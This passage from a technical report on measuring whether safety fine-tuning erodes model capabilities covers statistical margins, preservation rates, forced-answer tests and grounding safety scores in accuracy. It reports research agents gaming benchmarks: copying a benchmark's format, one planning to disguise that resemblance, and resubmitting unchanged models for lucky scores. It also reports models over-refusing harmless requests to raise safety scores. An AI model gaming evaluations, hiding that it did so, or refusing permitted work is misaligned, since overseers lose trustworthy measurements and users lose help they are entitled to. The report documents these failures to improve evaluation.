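All these sample sizes assume that questions are independent. Hong and colleagues warn that intervals are too narrow when observations fall into groups, as when several questions refer to one passage. If each passage has five questions and the changes within a passage have a correlation of 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the number of questions needed rises from 2,700 to about 4,900.

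A statistically significant drop can also be small enough to accept. Kübler and colleagues detected drops as small as 0.3 points, and on a large enough test set, a drop of that size would pass at a one-point margin.

### Counting every kind of change

A model can pass a non-inferiority test on average accuracy even if it loses many correct answers, because new correct answers can offset the losses. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. The model lost 3.56% of the answers and gained 3.61%, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 points. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to classify opinions in text. At one learning rate, average accuracy on the four tasks fell by only three points, but the model kept 82% of the answers it had previously got right. Both experiments used task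 training, not safety training, but gains can offset losses in the average in the same way.

The preservation rate needs a confidence bound too. In the 1,000-question example, the model lost 60 of 800 correct answers, or 7.5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that share is 9.0%, so the developer can claim a preservation rate of at least 91%.

Some of those losses may have nothing to do with training. Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci* that when a model samples its answers at random, its results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Turning off random sampling doesn't fully solve this, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about 10% of the questions it answered correctly in one run wrong in the next, so its preservation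 rate would be about 90% even without further training. A developer should therefore run the reference model twice and compare the trained model's losses with the losses between those two runs.

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) saved eight checkpoints from each training run and found that the answers to many questions switched back and forth between right and wrong. Which answers count as lost at one checkpoint therefore depends partly on when training stopped. Testing several training runs would show whether a method keeps losing the same answers.

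Gains on some benchmarks can also hide losses on others. If a model's scores on five benchmarks change by +4, −3, 0, +2 and −3 points, the average change is zero. *InstructReplay* (2026) counts only the declines, which average 1.2 points across the five benchmarks, and also reports the largest decline, which is three points. This measure needs a baseline too, because chance produces some declines even when the model's underlying accuracy has not changed. If 10% of results change on five benchmarks of 500 questions each, chance alone produces an average decline of about 0.6 points.

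The 60 lost answers in the example could also be losses of quite different kinds. Here is one possible breakdown.

| | Right after | Wrong | Refused | Abstained | No readable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 18 | 14 | 24 | 4 | 800 |
| Not right before | 50 | 96 | 2 | 52 | 0 | 200 |

Only 18 of the 60 became wrong answers. The 14 refusals suggest that the training data needs more harmless prompts that look alarming. The 24 abstentions suggest that the abstention reward is too high, or that the model can't distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In the second row, most of the 52 abstentions may be improvements, because "I don't know" is better than a confident wrong answer.

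### What a forced answer adds

To check whether the model retained the 24 answers it withheld, the developer can repeat those questions and tell the model to give its best guess. Suppose it gets 20 right. If each question has four options, some of those will be lucky guesses. A model that retained 19 answers and guessed the other five would get about 20 right, so this one probably kept about 19 and lost five. Binary RAR's 8B model passed a test of this kind.

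The reference model must take the same forced test, because otherwise the developer would compare a model that has to guess with one that could decline. The instruction to guess should still leave room for reasoning. Chen and colleagues let their models write out the working on GSM8K because accuracy collapsed when models this small had to give only the final answer.

A wrong forced answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president with a reply followed by program code, sometimes with the answer inside. Putting worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. If a model still fails a question with worked examples and several different wordings, lost knowledge becomes the more likely explanation. Refusals need a separate test, since a model that treats a question as dangerous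 may also refuse to guess.

### When the target distorts the test

An accuracy test is less informative once training has targeted accuracy, most simply because the test questions may overlap with the protected ones. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the opinion-classification task and measured its accuracy on four held-out tasks. Without protection, accuracy on those tasks fell by an average of 4.34 points. Mixing in examples from one earlier task only reduced the loss to 3.99 points. Mixing in examples from four earlier tasks raised average accuracy by 0.86 points when the examples were real and by 1.07 when the original model had written them. A developer who protected one task and tested only that task would have missed almost all of the loss.

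The automated researchers showed the same weakness in safety work. Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over a model. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on one related test that the agents had not been scored on, and it made the model worse on another.

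The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and one agent planned to disguise the data's resemblance to IFEval, which was part of the capability check. None of those ten attempts reached the top three for its problem. In 26 attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

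Developers keep the best of many attempts, so luck affects their results even without cheating. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error of about two points, the best score will be about five points too high. Testing many checkpoints also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints whose true loss is exactly at the margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

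A developer should retest the chosen model on new questions. To measure safety, Chen and colleagues used a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones with Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. They had no second test for accuracy, and used the same 700 capability questions to decide which methods were admissible and to produce the reported scores. A fresh test of accuracy would have been useful because about 63% of the proposed methods included some protection for general ability, such as a KL penalty or a sample of ordinary instructions.

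A model can also learn to score well without doing the task. Chen and colleagues ran their agents for a week on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and scored ten safety problems together using Petri. The highest-scoring version of the 32B model got 48.0 points but had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6. The four highest-scoring versions of the 72B model also refused too much and had become significantly worse at GSM8K. If the researchers had chosen by safety score alone, they would have picked one of those four.

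Answer verifiers have similar gaps. The program that graded GSM8K in this study took the last number in the response as the answer. Training against such a rule rewards any response whose last number is correct, even if the reasoning is nonsense. Using a different verifier for the final test can expose the problem, as a second judge did for SafeSearch's helpfulness scores.

Finally, a test can't reveal losses in areas it leaves out. The 300 MMLU questions in the automated-researcher study came from 57 subjects, about five questions each. A model that lost every answer in an average-sized subject would score less than two points lower and pass easily. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused its largest losses in culture and general knowledge but improved mathematics, so a check that relies on mathematics can miss the areas most at risk. None of the three capability tests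 contained long documents or required tool use, so they would have missed the kind of loss on hard search questions that may have occurred in one SafeSearch ablation.

The study's test on a production-scale model has a similar limitation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected attempts that increased over-refusal or made the model more aware that it was being tested. But they report only alignment scores for this model, which don't measure whether it kept its correct answers.

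### Grounding safety measurements in capability

Accuracy also affects how to read a safety score. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026) that many studies of fine-tuning and safety choose their training settings arbitrarily. Two studies of competing methods may use different learning rates, make different numbers of passes over the data and train different parts of the network, so their safety results aren't comparable. People who fine-tune a model in practice usually keep the version that does best at their task. The paper proposes that researchers do the same and measure safety on that version.

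Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied the reverse of safety training, where training on harmless tasks may weaken safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Four of these had checkable answers: GSM8K, two sets of science questions (ARC and Science10k) and a set of yes-or-no reading questions. For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then collected responses to 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to classify each response as harmful or not.

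They also tested SafeLoRA, which edits the adapter after training. It takes the difference between the model's weights with and without safety training and projects some of the adapter's updates onto that difference. The table gives task accuracy, followed by the percentage of harmful responses. For SafeLoRA, it includes both the checkpoint with the fewest harmful responses and the one with the highest accuracy.

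| Model and task | Before | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

The first row is the best argument for measuring both safety and accuracy. A developer who looked only at safety would choose the checkpoint with 2.5% harmful responses and miss one that was 18 points more accurate, with a harmful response rate 0.7 points higher. SafeLoRA doesn't always help. In the last row, both SafeLoRA checkpoints were less accurate than plain LoRA and gave more harmful responses.

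The 48.7% in the Qwen-4B row is probably misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered the harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Chen and colleagues' judge would make the opposite error and rate gibberish as harmless, so they rejected models whose responses were too short or repetitive. A model that has lost the ability to answer can therefore look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the judge.

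The conclusions also depended on the choice of safety test. Llama-8B trained on GSM8K gave fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on prompts that the researchers had selected from BeaverTails for clearly harmful intent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best checkpoint and to report its accuracy, which makes the scores slightly too high. Some scores from before training are implausibly low. Llama-1B scored 19.3% on ARC, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its replies were probably in a format that the scoring program could not read. The researchers acknowledge that format differences may have lowered some scores. A developer who based an accuracy floor on such a score would set it too low, and a model could then lose many correct answers while appearing to improve.
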